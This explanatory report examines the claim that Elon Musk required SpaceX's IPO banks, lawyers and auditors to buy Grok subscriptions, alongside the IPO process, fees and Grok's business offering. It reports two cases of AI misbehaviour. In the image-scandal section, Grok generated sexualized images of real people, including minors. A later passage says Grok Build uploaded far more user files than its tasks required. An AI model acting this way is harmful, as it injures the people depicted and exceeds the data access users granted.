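# Elon Musk's reported requirement that SpaceX's IPO advisers buy Grok subscriptions

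## SpaceX, Grok and the hiring of IPO advisers before April 2026

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on June 12, 2026, after the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. On April 3, The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, had reported that Musk was requiring firms that advised on the IPO, including its banks, lawyers and auditors, to pay for subscriptions to Grok, an AI chatbot, and that some banks had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars. At the time, SpaceX had owned Grok for only two months, and the advisers were competing for places on a deal of record size.

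### How Grok came to belong to SpaceX

Grok is both a chatbot and the family of AI models behind it. Musk started its maker, xAI, in March 2023, five months after he bought the social network Twitter, which he renamed X. xAI released Grok that November and built it into X. The two companies shared a product and an owner well before they combined their finances.

xAI took over X on March 28, 2025, in an all-stock deal that Fortune (2026) prices at $33 billion. SpaceX then took over xAI on February 2, 2026, also by an exchange of shares. Investors in xAI were to get 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each share they held, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) is the best source for the valuations. It reports values of $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI, citing people familiar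 with the matter. Some accounts put xAI at $125 billion, but that does not add up to the combined $1.25 trillion and is probably a garbled version of it.

Musk held a majority of the votes in SpaceX, xAI and X, so neither merger price was negotiated between independent parties. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, treats both mergers as "reorganizations of entities under common control" in the notes to the accounts. Under this treatment, SpaceX restated its past accounts to include X and xAI for every period shown, kept their assets at the old book values and removed transactions among the three companies. It gave no separate accounts for xAI or X.

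Fortune described the merger as part of Musk's habit of making deals between companies tied to him. Tesla, his car company, had earlier bought SolarCity, a solar firm that his cousins founded and whose board he chaired. In January 2026, Tesla disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI.

SpaceX now reports three lines of business: Space (rockets), Connectivity (Starlink satellite internet) and AI (Grok, X and the AI data centers). The combined company had revenue of $18.67 billion and a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The article links the purchase of xAI to plans for data centers in orbit.

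### How a company goes public

A US listing of this kind runs through roughly these steps:

1. The company picks the banks, law firms and auditor that will work on the offering. Each such appointment is a mandate.
2. Company and advisers write a registration statement, on a document called Form S-1, and the company submits a draft in confidence to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. Rakhrai (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX files confidentially for IPO*, explains the point of the secrecy: the company can take in the regulator's comments and revise before it discloses details to the public.
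3. The company files the S-1 openly. The main part of it is the prospectus, which sets out the business, the accounts and the risks for investors.
4. Executives and bankers present the company to investors in a round of meetings, the roadshow, and the banks collect orders.
5. The SEC declares the registration statement effective, the company and its lead banks settle the price, and the banks buy the new shares and resell them.
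6. The shares start trading on an exchange.

The banks that buy and resell the shares are the underwriters, known together as the syndicate. Their underwriting fee is the difference between what investors pay for the shares and what the banks pass on to the company, stated as a percentage of the money raised. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the confidential draft from March, contains the usual terms, under which the underwriters must take and pay for all of the shares if they take any. The banks therefore bear the risk of unsold stock, although they normally have orders from investors by the time they sign.

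Underwriters also help stabilize the price in the first weeks of trading. They may sell more shares than they have agreed to buy, then cover the difference by using a 30-day option to buy extra shares from the company or by buying shares in the market, which holds the price up. The bookrunners have the most influence in the syndicate. They manage the offering, collect the orders and allot the shares, so a fund manager who wants stock in a popular IPO has to ask them for it.

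An IPO needs two sets of lawyers because the company and the banks are on opposite sides of a contract. Gibson Dunn acts for SpaceX and gives the legal opinion that the new shares are valid. It had already worked on SpaceX's $17 billion purchase of wireless spectrum licenses from EchoStar in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Gibson Dunn, Davis Polk Tapped to Lead SpaceX IPO* (2026). Davis Polk acts for the underwriters, who need not pay for the shares until their counsel has approved certain legal matters. The term "SpaceX's advisers" therefore includes one of the offering's two main law firms even though its clients are the banks, not SpaceX.

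The auditor checks the accounts and gives an opinion on whether they "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances. Securities law requires the auditor to be independent of the company. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) has audited SpaceX since 2012, and it had a lot of work in the spring of 2026 because the merger with xAI required new accounts for past years as well. The March draft contains only the form of an audit report, with a note that PwC would be able to furnish the report once SpaceX had issued accounts reflecting the merger. The signed version in the June amendment dates the parts about the merger May 7. PwC had therefore not yet signed off on accounts that included xAI when The New York Times published its report on April 3.

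### How banks compete, and who holds the stronger hand

Companies choose their underwriters in what bankers call a bake-off. Each bank pitches for the work, typically with an estimate of the company's value, a list of investors it can bring in and a proposed fee. The best position is "lead left", named for where the bank's name appears on the prospectus cover, and the bank that holds it usually runs the deal.

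By December 2025, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and other banks were competing for roles in SpaceX's IPO. Morgan Stanley had an edge because of its close ties to Musk, according to sources cited in Reuters' *Morgan Stanley seen as front-runner for SpaceX IPO, sources say* (2025). By January 22, 2026, SpaceX was lining up Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley for the senior roles, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX lines up four banks for blockbuster IPO* (2026), a Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times. The story adds that other banks were likely to get roles and that SpaceX had made no final decisions.

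Banks do more than pitch to win a client like SpaceX. Morgan Stanley advised the company on its purchase of xAI, and the June amendment lists ten syndicate banks whose affiliates took part in a bridge loan to SpaceX, a short-term loan that funds a borrower until it raises longer-term money.

Banks wanted the mandate for the fee and for their rank. Even a small percentage of tens of billions of dollars is a large sum. Investment banks also measure themselves by their yearly revenue from share sales, and the contest for first place was close. According to The Daily Upside's *SpaceX Prospectus Highlights Wall Street's Battle for Underwriting Crown*, Morgan Stanley led Wall Street in 2025 with just under $2 billion, but Goldman Sachs overtook it in the fourth quarter and stayed ahead in the first quarter of 2026, with $535 million against $396 million. One deal of SpaceX's size could decide which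 bank finished the year on top. Bankers also expected two other AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to follow with giant listings, and a bank could cite its work on the biggest IPO in history when competing for them.

In most IPOs, the company and its banks depend on each other. A little-known company needs a bank's reputation and contacts to get investors' attention at all. SpaceX did not need that help, and it had more willing banks than senior roles to give them. It could assign those roles one by one, so a bank that withdrew would lose the whole deal, while SpaceX would lose one of about twenty banks. Musk was also chief executive and chairman and held a majority of the votes, so few people at SpaceX could overrule a condition he set.

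SpaceX's leverage over its advisers had limits. Only a handful of banks can place tens of billions of dollars of stock, and SpaceX could hardly have gone ahead if all of them had refused, though rivals for the same mandate rarely refuse together. PwC was harder to replace than any single bank because a new auditor would have had to go over three years of accounts with the listing a few months away. Any leverage over PwC would have come mainly from the prospect of later work, and less from the threat of immediate dismissal. That is an inference from how audits work, and nobody has reported such a threat.

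### Where SpaceX stood at the end of March 2026

The offering grew while the banks were competing for it. In December 2025, SpaceX planned to raise well over $30 billion at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to Pursue 2026 IPO Raising Far Above $30 Billion* (2025). By the spring, the expected value was $1.75 trillion. Rakhrai put the sum to be raised at $50 billion, while Lipschultz and Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals*, put it at up to $75 billion. Even $50 billion would be well above the record $29 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019.

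On March 31, Reuters reporter Echo Wang reported that a syndicate of at least 21 banks was working on a June listing, code-named Project Apex. The syndicate eventually had 23 banks. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citigroup were the active bookrunners, the lead banks that manage the deal. Citigroup had not been among the four banks named in January.

SpaceX sent its confidential draft to the SEC on March 30, the date on the cover of the draft, which is now public. Renaissance Capital, a firm that tracks IPOs, gives the same date. Axios says April 1, which most likely comes from the news coverage, since Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to File Confidentially for IPO Before AI Rivals* (2026) appeared that day.

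The draft names Gibson Dunn, Davis Polk and PwC, but no bank. The cover is blank under the heading for the joint book-running managers, as are the spaces for the number of shares each underwriter would take and for the fee. Early drafts often have such blanks, so they do not prove that SpaceX was still undecided. Public reporting does suggest, though, that the lead position was open for a while. Morgan Stanley had been the favorite for lead left in December, but Goldman Sachs had the leading role on May 19, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Is Said to Lead SpaceX’s Mega-IPO Bank Lineup* (2026), with Morgan Stanley beside it as a lead bank and the other three in alphabetical order. A bank could therefore have had a place in the syndicate at the end of March and still have been competing for its rank and its share of the fee.

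In the same draft's section on underwriting, SpaceX states that some of the underwriters and their affiliates have been, are or may become its customers "in arm's length transactions", meaning on terms that unrelated parties would accept. The wording covers any product, including Starlink connections, advertising on X and, since February, Grok. A bank that bought Grok subscriptions in January 2026 would have been paying xAI, a separate Musk company with its own investors, and the money would not have appeared in SpaceX's accounts at the time. From February 2 the same payment counted as SpaceX revenue, so a bank on the IPO that bought Grok was adding to the sales figures that investors would use to judge the shares it was preparing to sell.

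## The New York Times report of April 3, 2026

The article appeared on a Friday, four days after SpaceX sent its confidential draft to the SEC. According to its headline, which The Slop News lists among its sources, big banks hoping for a share of the IPO "must subscribe" to Grok. The April coverage of the Grok requirement goes back to this one article, so repetition by other outlets is not additional evidence for the requirement.

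### The claims and the people behind them

Boing Boing's post *Musk makes banks buy his crappy chatbot* is hostile to Musk, but it reproduces three paragraphs of the Times article word for word, including the attribution. The Times wrote that Musk "is requiring" the firms advising on the IPO to subscribe to Grok, and it counted auditors and law firms among them as well as banks. It cited four people who were "not authorized to speak publicly about confidential discussions". Three of them also said some banks had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars and had begun to connect Grok to their IT systems. The technology site TechSpot gives the sourcing for two smaller claims in the article.

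| Claim | People cited | Where the count appears |
|---|---|---|
| Musk requires advisers on the IPO to subscribe to Grok | Four | Boing Boing, TechSpot |
| Some banks have agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars | Three of the four | Boing Boing, TechSpot |
| Those banks have started to integrate Grok into their IT systems | Three of the four | Boing Boing, TechSpot |
| Musk also asked banks to advertise on X, but pressed this less | Two | TechSpot |
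| SpaceX left its advisers' names off the confidential filing | One | TechSpot |

Four sources are a fair number for a story about private negotiations, but they may not be independent. The Times does not identify their employers, so they could have worked at four different firms or heard the same account from one colleague. It attributes some details to fewer than four people, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the reporters kept track of what each person knew.

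The claim with the thinnest sourcing is the easiest to check because the March draft is now public. The draft leaves out the banks but names both law firms and the auditor, so the source, or TechSpot's summary of the source, was right about the banks and wrong about the others. Someone who spoke to the Times evidently knew something about the draft while it was still secret. That person may not have been one of the four who described the Grok requirement, so the correct detail about the banks only modestly supports the main claim.

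*Elon Musk insists banks working on SpaceX IPO must buy Grok subscriptions* (Brodkin, 2026), published by Ars Technica, quotes the Times report at the greatest length. In the quoted passages, the Times says that Musk "insisted" that the banks buy the chatbot services and "asked" them to advertise on X, and that he was "less adamant" about the advertising. Since the Times used a milder verb for the milder request, its choice of the word "requiring" was deliberate.

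The article is less clear about when the condition applied. Its title refers to banks "seeking a piece" of the IPO, which would make the subscription a condition of being hired, but its text refers to advisers already "working on" it. Both descriptions could have been accurate in early April, when the ranking of the banks was still open. A requirement implies some penalty for refusing, but the passages that Brodkin and Boing Boing quote mention none. Readers have to infer whether a firm that refused would have lost the mandate, a higher rank or only Musk's goodwill.

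### The request to advertise on X

Banks' spending on X ads, like their spending on Grok, would have counted as SpaceX revenue. The request to advertise applied only to banks, while the Grok requirement also covered law firms and auditors. The Times did not give an amount for the advertising or name any bank that agreed to it.

A bank could have satisfied a request for advertising at little cost, by running a small campaign and ending it after a few weeks. Software that a bank has connected to its own systems takes more work to install and remove. If Musk wanted revenue that would last beyond the listing, he had reason to press harder for the subscriptions, although nobody has reported that this was his reasoning.

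Several retellings lost the distinction. The advertising trade publication MediaPost put both requests under the word "demand" in its headline, *Musk Said To Demand SpaceX IPO Investors Buy Grok Subs*, although the article quotes the "less adamant" line. The headline also calls the banks "IPO investors", which confuses the firms that sell the shares with the people who buy them. The news aggregator Particle.news went further in *Musk Links SpaceX IPO Roles to Grok Purchases and X Ad Buys*, listing advertising on X among the things advisers "must" buy, which the Times did not report.

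### How the wording shifted

Other changes affect how serious the requirement looks. An early Reuters version was headlined *Musk asks SpaceX IPO banks to buy Grok AI subscriptions, NYT reports*, but its first sentence said he was "requiring" the purchases. BTW Media's *Musk ties SpaceX IPO talks to Grok AI adoption*, which cites Reuters, also says Musk asked, and describes banks as "being encouraged to demonstrate engagement" with his other businesses. A reader who saw only that version would have mistaken the condition for a suggestion.

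Accounts also differ on the sum. The sentence that Boing Boing reproduces gives "tens of millions" without specifying a time period. Mishra, reporting for Reuters on the same day, attributed to the Times a figure of tens of millions of dollars "a year". The Times may have revised its text during the day, or Reuters may have drawn on another passage of the article. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Leverages SpaceX's Record IPO To Force Banks Into Grok Subscriptions* (2026) gives "millions annually", and PYMNTS's *Musk Wants SpaceX IPO Banks to Become Grok Subscribers* gives only "millions".

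These versions describe very different amounts of money. If, for example, three banks had each agreed to pay $30 million, the total would be $90 million as a single payment, or $270 million over three years if the price were annual. TechSpot, citing a person who had reviewed xAI's finances, puts xAI's yearly revenue from AI at about $1 billion, so the annual version would add around 9%. The original sentence is also ambiguous, since "some of the banks" might have agreed to tens of millions each or between them. The evidence supports nothing more precise than "tens of millions of dollars, period unstated."

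The third change concerns who agreed. The Times wrote "some of the banks". Newser's *Musk Sets Condition for Banks to Share in SpaceX's IPO* (2026) changed this to "several Wall Street giants", which is a guess about their size. Wallstreetcn's *Wall Street Wants a Piece of the SpaceX IPO Action?* (2026) names the five lead banks and refers to an agreement between Musk and "these banks", which implies that all five agreed. Engadget joked in *Banks working on the SpaceX IPO reportedly have to subscribe to Grok* that readers could "probably assume" all the named banks and law firms were installing the software. No reporting supports that assumption for the whole list.

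### The firms on the list

The Times named five banks that it expected to work on the offering: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley. It also named two law firms working on the IPO, Gibson Dunn and Davis Polk. A firm's inclusion in this list is not evidence that it bought Grok subscriptions.

The spending claim covers only banks. The Times described the requirement as applying to law firms and auditors too, but nobody has reported that Gibson Dunn, Davis Polk or the auditor, PwC, agreed to subscribe. PwC does not appear in the list.

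The list was also incomplete, since the syndicate already had at least 21 banks. "Some of the banks" could therefore mean two or three of the five lead banks, or it could include smaller firms. The lead banks had larger budgets and the most to gain from the deal (the Times estimated total fees of more than $500 million), so they are more likely to have bought a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. This is an inference and does not identify any bank.

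### Replies from SpaceX and the banks

Musk and a SpaceX spokesman did not respond to the Times or Reuters, and Benzinga got no immediate answer from the company. Brodkin also contacted SpaceX and said he would add any comment he received.

In the early Reuters version, none of the five banks had yet replied. By Mishra's version, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America had declined to comment, and Morgan Stanley had not immediately responded. Reuters did not report contacting the law firms or PwC.

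The four refusals to comment reveal little, because banks seldom discuss a client's business during a deal, and even a bank that had bought nothing would have had good reason not to contradict a story about Musk while competing for his favor. Musk's silence is a little more noticeable because, according to TechSpot, he posted 18 times that Friday to promote Grok's latest update.

Musk sometimes rejects press reports outright. On July 1, after the listing, he called a Wall Street Journal story "utterly false", according to Reuters' *Musk denies WSJ report that SpaceX showed AI handset prototype before IPO*. That story, also based on people familiar with the matter, said SpaceX had shown investors a prototype AI device before the IPO. No similar denial of the Grok report has surfaced from Musk, SpaceX or any bank. This is at most weak evidence that the report was accurate, because people do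 not deny every false story about them, and before the listing Musk had more reason to be careful about public statements on the offering.

### What other newsrooms found

The most substantial follow-up was Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Races to Get Wall Street Firms to Use Grok Chatbot*, published on May 13, 2026. Citing its own anonymous sources, it reported that Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Apollo Global Management had begun using Grok internally alongside other companies' AI software. Valor Equity Partners, another investment firm, was also using it. The article refers to "some banks signing up for Grok" and presents the effort as part of a push to raise revenue before the IPO. xAI did not immediately reply to a request for comment on the story, according to PYMNTS's *xAI Pursues Finance Sector Growth Before SpaceX IPO*.

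Bloomberg Law's reporting corroborates part of the Times's April report, that at least one lead bank was using Grok and more than one bank had signed up. It gives less support to the claim that Musk had made the purchase a condition of working on the IPO. Bloomberg Law describes the firms as having ties to Musk's business empire and says that xAI "recruited" them to test the product. Apollo and Valor used Grok but were not among the advisers that the Times named in April, which shows that a firm could have reasons to try it other than a place in the underwriting syndicate. Morgan Stanley, which has a long relationship with Musk, may have had such reasons too.

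The Information's *Why xAI Has an Uphill Battle Selling Grok to Businesses* also identifies Morgan Stanley as an xAI customer. Two people who had worked for xAI said that big clients, including Morgan Stanley and the data company Palantir, were generally running small tests, each of which brought in hundreds of thousands of dollars or single-digit millions. That is well short of tens of millions from one bank. If the tests came before the IPO talks, Morgan Stanley was already a customer, and the requirement could have meant a larger contract instead of a first one. If the tests were still its only business with xAI in April, either other banks had made the big commitments or the Times's figure was a total for several banks. The available reporting fits either account.

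Morgan Stanley was the only lead bank that reporters had identified as a Grok user, but Goldman Sachs got the top place on the prospectus. Using Grok was evidently not enough to win that place, although Goldman Sachs may also have subscribed without this being reported.

The Times covered the banks again in early June, in Hirsch's *Wall Street goes gaga for Elon Musk's SpaceX*, which described at length how the 23 firms in the syndicate were promoting the shares. The article again drew on sources who were not allowed to speak publicly. It neither repeated nor corrected the claim about Grok.

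### What the report leaves open

No public report links a specific bank to a specific price. There is a source for Morgan Stanley's use of Grok, but not for any commitment the bank may have made in April. The Times reported that banks had "agreed to spend" money, not that they had paid it, and did not give the length of the contracts. A bank could have signed for a single year, or kept the right to cancel once SpaceX had listed. The paper also did not report whether the firms agreed to a minimum number of users, or whether SpaceX set different terms for banks, law firms and auditors.

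It is also unclear whether anyone refused. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Leaves Some Banks Peeved at Junior Roles in IPO Lineup* (2026) reported on June 10 that several junior banks were working for relatively small fees. Some, including Société Générale and Mizuho, had learned only in recent weeks that they would be co-managers, the lowest rank in an IPO syndicate. No reporting connects smaller roles to buying less Grok, and a bank can rank low simply because it has fewer investors to bring.

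The filings don't show whether any bank left between the March draft and the final prospectus, because the draft names no banks. The syndicate did not shrink between the end of March and June, so a mass withdrawal is unlikely, but one or two banks could have left quietly.

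## What Grok offered a bank in spring 2026

When the Times article appeared, xAI had been selling Grok on dedicated business plans for three months. A bank that signed up in early April was buying from a company with little experience of corporate customers.

### Plans, prices and data terms

xAI's *Introducing Grok Business and Grok Enterprise* (2025), the launch post from December 30, describes two plans. Grok Business costs $30 a month per seat, meaning per employee with an account. A team can share conversations, track its usage and search its files on Google Drive, where Grok shows employees only the files they can already open. Grok Enterprise has no list price. It adds controls that a large company expects, such as single sign-on (employees log in through the company's own account system) and more advanced audit tools.

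Enterprise customers can also add Vault, a feature that keeps their data on separate systems and lets them hold the encryption keys. Without it, Grok handles their data on what xAI calls the "shared consumer stack", the systems that also serve the public. A bank would have had good reason to insist on Vault. xAI does not publish the price.

Banks can also connect their own software to Grok through an API, which sends text to the model and returns its answer. xAI charges for this by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. The data terms for API customers are in the *Enterprise FAQs* of SpaceXSI, one of the newer company names on xAI's web pages. The company does not train its models on business data unless the customer agrees to this in exchange for free credits. It deletes prompts and answers within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them or it and the customer agree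 otherwise in writing. A limited number of its staff may read customer data, for example to investigate a security incident.

The October 2026 version of SpaceXSI's *Security* describes a stricter option, "zero data retention", under which xAI never saves API prompts or answers to disk. The option also disables Collections, the document store that xAI recommended in its launch post for searching a data room, where the parties to a deal share confidential papers. On those terms, a bank using the API cannot have Grok search stored deal documents if it wants xAI to keep nothing.

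### What tens of millions of dollars would buy

At the list price of $360 per seat per year, $20 million buys about 55,600 seats for a year. In 2024, ITPro's *JP Morgan rolls out in-house chatbot to boost productivity* reported that 50,000 employees were roughly 15% of JPMorgan's staff, which implies a workforce of about 330,000. A $20 million contract would cover about one in six JPMorgan employees. Goldman Sachs has fewer than 50,000 employees, so the same contract would buy more seats than it has employees.

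Big customers usually negotiate discounts, which would raise the number of seats further. A bank the size of Goldman Sachs that committed tens of millions of dollars a year would therefore have to be buying a lot besides seats, or more seats than it needed. But a three-year contract totaling $20 million would buy about 18,500 seats, a plausible number for any of the five lead banks.

A contract could include Vault, installation help, and use of the API. xAI was also sending engineers to work in customers' offices, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sends Engineers to Client Sites to Win Business from OpenAI* (2026). PYMNTS reported that the company was trying to sell finance firms access to its computing resources.

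Ordinary API use probably wouldn't account for much of the money. Vals AI's *CorpFin*, a test of how well models answer questions about long credit agreements, lists the Grok 4.3 model at $1.25 per million input tokens. Each question uses about 80,000 tokens, which cost roughly ten cents. At that price, $20 million would cover about 200 million questions, or some 600 for every JPMorgan employee. AI tools that write software for hours at a time use far more tokens, and renting computing power could cost even more, so a large contract without many seats is possible, though no reporting describes one.

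### How Grok compared with its rivals

xAI launched Grok 4.3 on April 30, so a bank that signed up at the start of the month would have begun with Grok 4.20. The two versions differ considerably. The table compares them with the leading models of that spring on a broad index of ability and on the credit-agreement test.

| Model | Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | Credit agreements (Vals AI) |
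|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 60 | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 57 | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 57 | 64.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53 | 68.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 49 | 63.7% |

*xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the index scores for Grok, and *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* gives those for its rivals. Grok was clearly behind on the index, which combines ten tests of economically useful work. The gap was wider on GDPval-AA, which ranks models by comparing their work on professional tasks. Based on the GDPval-AA ratings, Grok 4.3 would be expected to beat GPT-5.5 about 17% of the time, and Grok 4.20 would be expected to beat it about 3% of the time.

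Grok did much better at reading documents, which is a large part of what junior bankers and lawyers do. Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were effectively tied on credit agreements, with scores a tenth of a point apart on 858 questions. Grok 4.3 also came first in Vals AI's *CaseLaw*, a test on Canadian court cases, with 79% against 73% for the older GPT-5.1. Grok 4.20 scored best of any model on Artificial Analysis' measure of avoiding invented answers, which is valuable in a bank. Grok 4.3 cost a quarter as much as GPT-5.5 for input and a twelfth as much for output.

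Few businesses had adopted Grok, however. Netskope, a security firm that monitors corporate web traffic, found that 2 in every 1,000 users at its client companies used Grok, down from a peak of 5. *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story*, a May Reuters article in The Standard, reports this figure and adds that these Grok users spent less than half as much time with it as ChatGPT users spent with ChatGPT. A survey by Enterprise Technology Research found a higher figure, with 7% of companies actively using Grok, according to Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*. The two figures are compatible because a company counts as a user even if only a handful of its staff have accounts.

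In March, 52% of finance companies that use the payments firm Ramp were already paying for Anthropic's products and 46% for OpenAI's, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, which gives no figure for xAI.

Grok was more popular with the public, but estimates vary with the measure. Fortune (2026) cites one count that gave it 15.2% of the US market for chatbot apps in January, up from 1.6% a year earlier. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* reports that it had only 3.4% of web traffic to AI services in the spring, against 56.7% for ChatGPT, 25.5% for Gemini and 6% for Claude. Grok's app downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April.

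The US government, like a big bank, is a huge, security-conscious customer. Its agencies mostly did without Grok, even though they could have it for 42 cents each. In the agencies' 2025 records, Reuters counted more than 400 AI uses with a named supplier. Three involved Grok or xAI, and 234 involved technology based on OpenAI's models. The records leave out the Pentagon, which had a $200 million deal with xAI, and many entries do not name a product.

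Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported in April that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools worked better, and that some xAI employees were using Claude to write code.

### The image scandal

xAI launched the business plans during a scandal. Users were getting Grok to turn photographs of real people, including minors, into sexualized images, which Grok sometimes posted on X. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok Business and Enterprise with compelling vault* questioned whether xAI's internal safeguards were good enough for corporate customers. At the peak in January, Grok was producing thousands of these images an hour, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Social Media Today. X then restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users. By the end of January, the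 British media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general had all opened investigations.

The scandal was relevant to a bank even though it would have little use for Grok's image tools and an administrator might be able to turn them off. xAI had released a feature without adequate safeguards and had been slow to contain the harm. A bank also had to consider how paying for Grok while those investigations were open would look to clients and staff.

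xAI disclosed little that would have helped an outside reviewer. In December 2025, researchers at Stanford gave the company no points for disclosing which user data it trained its models on, according to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*. The contract terms for businesses rule out such training by default, but a reviewer would have had to take xAI's word for how it kept the two kinds of data apart, or negotiate a right to inspect.

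### What a bank checks before it connects an outside chatbot

US banks answer to their regulators for what their suppliers do. In June 2023, the three federal banking agencies issued guidance that divides a supplier relationship into planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination, and calls for closer scrutiny of more important services. Separate guidance on models, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency first issued in 2011, led banks to set up teams that test models independently of the people who want to use them. Such guidance is not legally binding, but examiners look at how a bank manages these risks.

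A bank's security team examines how the supplier stores data, who can see it and what happens after a breach. Lawyers negotiate liability and the right to end the contract. Technical staff then test the product on the bank's own tasks. Morgan Stanley tests every AI use before it goes live, according to OpenAI, which supplies the bank. JPMorgan bars its staff from consumer chatbots because of the client data it holds. Approval can also be partial or temporary. In June, JPMorgan blocked its Hong Kong employees from using Claude, according to *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Fortune, 2026).

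Deal information needs the most care. Investment bankers know about mergers and share sales before the public does, and a leak can lead to insider trading and lose the bank the client. Banks therefore separate the teams that hold this information from those that trade. A chatbot with access to email and shared files can undo that separation by showing a document to someone who should not see it, so the bank has to check that Grok respects every restriction on the bank's files, including those outside Google Drive.

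Grok also posed a confidentiality risk that most software does not, because its owner was both a client of the banks and a competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose listings the banks also hoped to win. A banker who asked Grok about either company might have sent that company's plans to xAI's servers. Vault and a ban on training would reduce that risk considerably, and a bank could also avoid using Grok on those deals.

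An incident in July showed that the concern about data was reasonable. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, had been uploading far more of its users' files than it needed, including 5.1 gigabytes in one test of a task that required 192 kilobytes. No reviewer could have known this in April, but security tests ordinarily check for unexpected uploads.

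The banks already connecting Grok to their systems in early April had little time for such a review. They may have kept the first installations small, or built on earlier tests, as Morgan Stanley could have done. They may also have hurried the review to please Musk, although no source reports this.

### Reasons a bank could have had of its own

Large banks were already buying several AI models at once. JPMorgan built its internal portal, LLM Suite, so that it could swap outside models in and out, according to American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*. About 250,000 employees have access to it, and around half use it daily, according to CeFPro Connect. Adding another model to a system like this takes much less work than installing a first chatbot. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that 81% of large companies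 surveyed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were using or testing at least three families of models. The firm invests in AI companies and so has an interest in a growing market, but the finding fits what the banks were doing.

Grok was also cheap and good at reading contracts, and it could search posts on X as they appeared, which is useful to traders because news often breaks there. To address Grok's weaknesses in finance, xAI was recruiting bankers, portfolio managers and credit analysts in March to train the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). Underwriters had another reason to try Grok, since they would soon have to describe SpaceX's AI business to investors.

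Like Apollo and Valor, the payments company Shift4 had no reported role in the IPO. It decided to replace ChatGPT with Grok after xAI's engineers worked at its offices, though it kept Claude for coding. But Shift4 still had a tie to Musk through its founder, Jared Isaacman, who is his ally.

These reasons could easily justify a trial, or a few thousand seats for the staff who would benefit most. Five thousand seats cost $1.8 million a year at list price. It is harder to see why a bank would commit tens of millions of dollars on the product's merits alone, especially since Bloomberg Law reported in May that financiers were rarely using Grok.

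## The fees at stake and what banks have done for earlier mandates

Banks that agreed in April to spend tens of millions of dollars on Grok expected to earn more than that from the IPO. The Times estimated the fees at over $500 million. *Elon Musk Has a Strange Requirement for Banks Working on SpaceX's IPO* (Small, 2026) says the five lead banks would share that sum for an offering of more than $50 billion. On those figures, the fees would be about 1% of the money raised, and each lead bank would earn $100 million on average.

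In June, SpaceX paid the banks close to the estimated total. They had expected to earn about that much for selling $50 billion of shares, but they sold $75 billion and split the fees among many more firms.

### How the banks divided the fee

Under SpaceX's *Underwriting Agreement* (2026), signed on June 11, the banks bought shares at $134.10 and offered them to the public at $135. They kept the 90-cent difference, which comes to $500 million on 555,555,555 shares, or 0.67% of the money raised. orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026) gives the same total, taken from the cover of the final prospectus.

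The agreement also states how many shares each bank took, and multiplying by 90 cents gives each bank's fee.

| Underwriters | Shares each | Fee each |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | 111.1 million | $100 million |
| Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan | 83.3 million | $75 million |
| Barclays, Deutsche Bank, RBC, UBS, Wells Fargo | 11.1 million | $10 million |
| Twelve others, including Mizuho and Société Générale | 2.3 million | $2.1 million |

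*SpaceX Strikes Rare Deal to Pay $0 to Bankers for IPO Greenshoe* (Natarajan, Hughes and Gillespie, 2026) reports the same amounts for the top and bottom ranks. Together, the five lead banks took $425 million, or 85% of the total. The agreement lists 22 underwriters, one fewer than most accounts of the syndicate. *SpaceX lowballed its bankers on fees* (Tully, 2026) counts the boutique bank Allen & Co. among the underwriters, but the agreement does not list it, which may explain the difference.

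SpaceX paid no fee on the extra shares that the banks could buy under their 30-day option, known as the greenshoe. In its confidential draft of March 30 and again in its draft of May 7, SpaceX priced those shares at the offer price less the underwriting discount, which meant it planned to pay a fee on them. In a late change, SpaceX told investors in its June 1 amendment that the banks would get no discount on the option shares.

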